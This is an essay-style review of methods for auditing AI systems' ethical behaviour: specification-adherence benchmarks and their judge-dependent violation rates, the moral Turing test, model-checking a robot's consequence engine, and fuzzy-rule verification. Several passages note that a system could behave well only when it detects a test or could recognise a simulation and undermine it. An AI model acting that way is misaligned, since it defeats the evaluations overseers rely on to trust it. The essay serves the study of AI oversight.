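Several groups now measure how closely language models follow their specifications. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *SpecEval*, split developers' specifications into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used language models to judge the replies. They found gaps of up to 20% between a developer's specification, its model's behaviour and its model's judgements, which one would expect to agree. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's own tests for its Model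 Spec. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their specifications and how they try to ensure it.

The measured rate of rule-breaking depends on how violations are counted. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested each rule with four prompts: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case, and a request that pressed the model to break the rule. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke the hard rules in OpenAI's specification on 36.2% of prompts, while two Claude models broke the hard rules in Anthropic's specification on 0% and 3.4%. The paper's abstract gives 70.7% for GPT-4o because it counts a rule as broken if the model failed any of the rule's prompts.

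These figures don't show that Anthropic is much better at training models to follow a specification. The Claude models also broke OpenAI's hard rules, on about 19% of prompts, so part of the gap arises because OpenAI's document is harder to follow. GPT-4o's age also explains some of its failures, as it was 16 months older than the version of the Model Spec in the test. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-4o broke 41.5% of OpenAI's hard rules and the newer GPT-5.5 broke 31.7%, but two Claude models broke only 22% to 23%.

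The measured violation rate also depends on the judge. When Rhodes and Singer had two other language models judge a sample of the same replies, GPT-4o's violation rate went from 35.0% to 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other. The ranking of the models hardly changed. An auditor can therefore use such tests to compare systems, but a single violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it. The rates are also probably too high, because the method sometimes dropped a rule's qualifications and so tested a stricter rule than the developer had written.

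An ethical model is more useful than a violation rate for predicting the next decision, but breaking the rate down can suggest what the model should include. GPT-4o's overall compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.213 lower on prompts that applied pressure than on direct requests. The Claude models' scores did not fall. A good ethical model of GPT-4o would therefore need a term for user pressure, whatever values it contained.

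### The moral Turing test

All these checks judge a system by its behaviour. The best-known proposal of this kind is the moral Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. An observer compares a machine's moral conduct with people's, without knowing which is which. The related ethical Turing test compares the machine's answers with an ethicist's. The machine passes if a significant number match, according to *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025). Anderson and Anderson used this test to evaluate GenEth.

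A machine can pass such a test just by imitating the answers people usually give, or by behaving well only when it detects a test. Counting matches also treats all errors alike, so a machine that agrees with ethicists on nine questions out of ten gets the same score whether its tenth answer would cause a minor discourtesy or a death. People are also a doubtful standard, since a machine as dishonest as the average person would be hard to distinguish from a person.

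In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) conclude that the test is insufficient for evaluating an autonomous system and propose verification instead. Designers would build a system that represents its norms explicitly and uses them to make decisions, so that others could check the decision-making itself. Arnold and Scheutz later worked with Kasenberg to infer norms from behaviour, but these norms do not meet this standard because the system may not contain them.

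### Proving what a robot will choose

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) use a model checker to verify a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each action open to a robot and removes the ethically worse ones. The engine first keeps the actions that are best for humans, then chooses from those the ones that are best for the robot. The model checker explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

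Dennis and colleagues placed a simulated robot and two simulated humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could prevent a fall by getting in the way. They could not prove that no human would ever fall in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the human. They did prove that neither human falls in if the robot registers the danger and has a safe path to them.

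The engine does not distinguish between the two humans, but an observer who saw only the results might infer that the robot cared more about the first. The first human never fell into the hole, while the second fell in about 72% of the time. This happened because the robot's first move towards its goal always took it to a far corner, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. Reading the program keeps an observer from inventing this mismatch too.

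Dennis and colleagues then checked the engine on its own. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes, and the model checker tried all 65,536 possibilities. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Observing the engine's decisions could not establish this for every case.

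The proof covers only what the engine chooses given its predictions, so it does not rule out harmful choices when the predictions are wrong. It also does not show that the priorities are right. The designers decided that humans come before the robot, and the model checker confirmed that the program follows this order, but the same check would pass a program written to put the robot first. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can lead the robot into a position where every available action is bad.

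More recent work extends verification to rules that involve matters of degree. Dyoub and Lisi write a medical assistant's ethics as fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "the risk is high" can be partly true. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which conclusions can lead to which others, and use it to look for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. Here is an invented example of a contradiction:

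- If the patient refuses medicine and the risk is high, the case is urgent.
- If the case is urgent and the patient is alone, call a doctor.
- If the patient refuses medicine, the risk is high and the patient is alone, do not call a doctor.

Each rule looks reasonable, and the conflict appears only when someone combines the first two. Xie and colleagues look for similar conflicts in the Model Spec, but they keep the rules in ordinary language because translating them into logic can lose the difference between "should" and "must". Neither check can show that the rules are good.

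### Systems without explicit rules

The main reply to Arnold and Scheutz is that many learned systems, including language models, have no explicit reasoner to verify. A ban on deploying unverifiable systems would be consistent, but it would exclude most of the systems people now want to audit.

One compromise is to put explicit rules around the learned system. Companies already use guardrails, programs that block a language model's output if it breaks a policy. Rhodes and Singer cite SingGuard, a 2026 guardrail that can apply different policies at run time. They point out that someone must first identify the rules for a guardrail to enforce. Verification would also be harder than it was for the consequence engine, because SingGuard is built on a language model. Even a perfect guardrail would show only which outputs are blocked, not which of the permitted options the system prefers.

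Another compromise is to test the system's decisions in a simulated world. *The “big red button” is too late* proposes a layer of software beneath a robot's main programs that generates scenarios and runs the robot through them. This layer is meant for systems that can learn, which need monitoring throughout their operation. The paper concedes that this approach is less ideal than verifying an explicit ethical architecture. The testing again relies on behaviour, so a system that recognises the simulation could undermine it.

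An observer can also verify the inferred model. If it is a short program or a list of rules, a model checker could prove, for example, that it never chooses to hit a person when another option is available. The proof would apply to the vehicle only as far as the model matches the vehicle's decisions. If the model mispredicts one decision in a hundred, the proof does not cover that decision, which may be the one in which the vehicle hits somebody. The observer should therefore use the proof to choose further tests, staging cases in which the model is proven to spare the pedestrian and checking that the vehicle does too.
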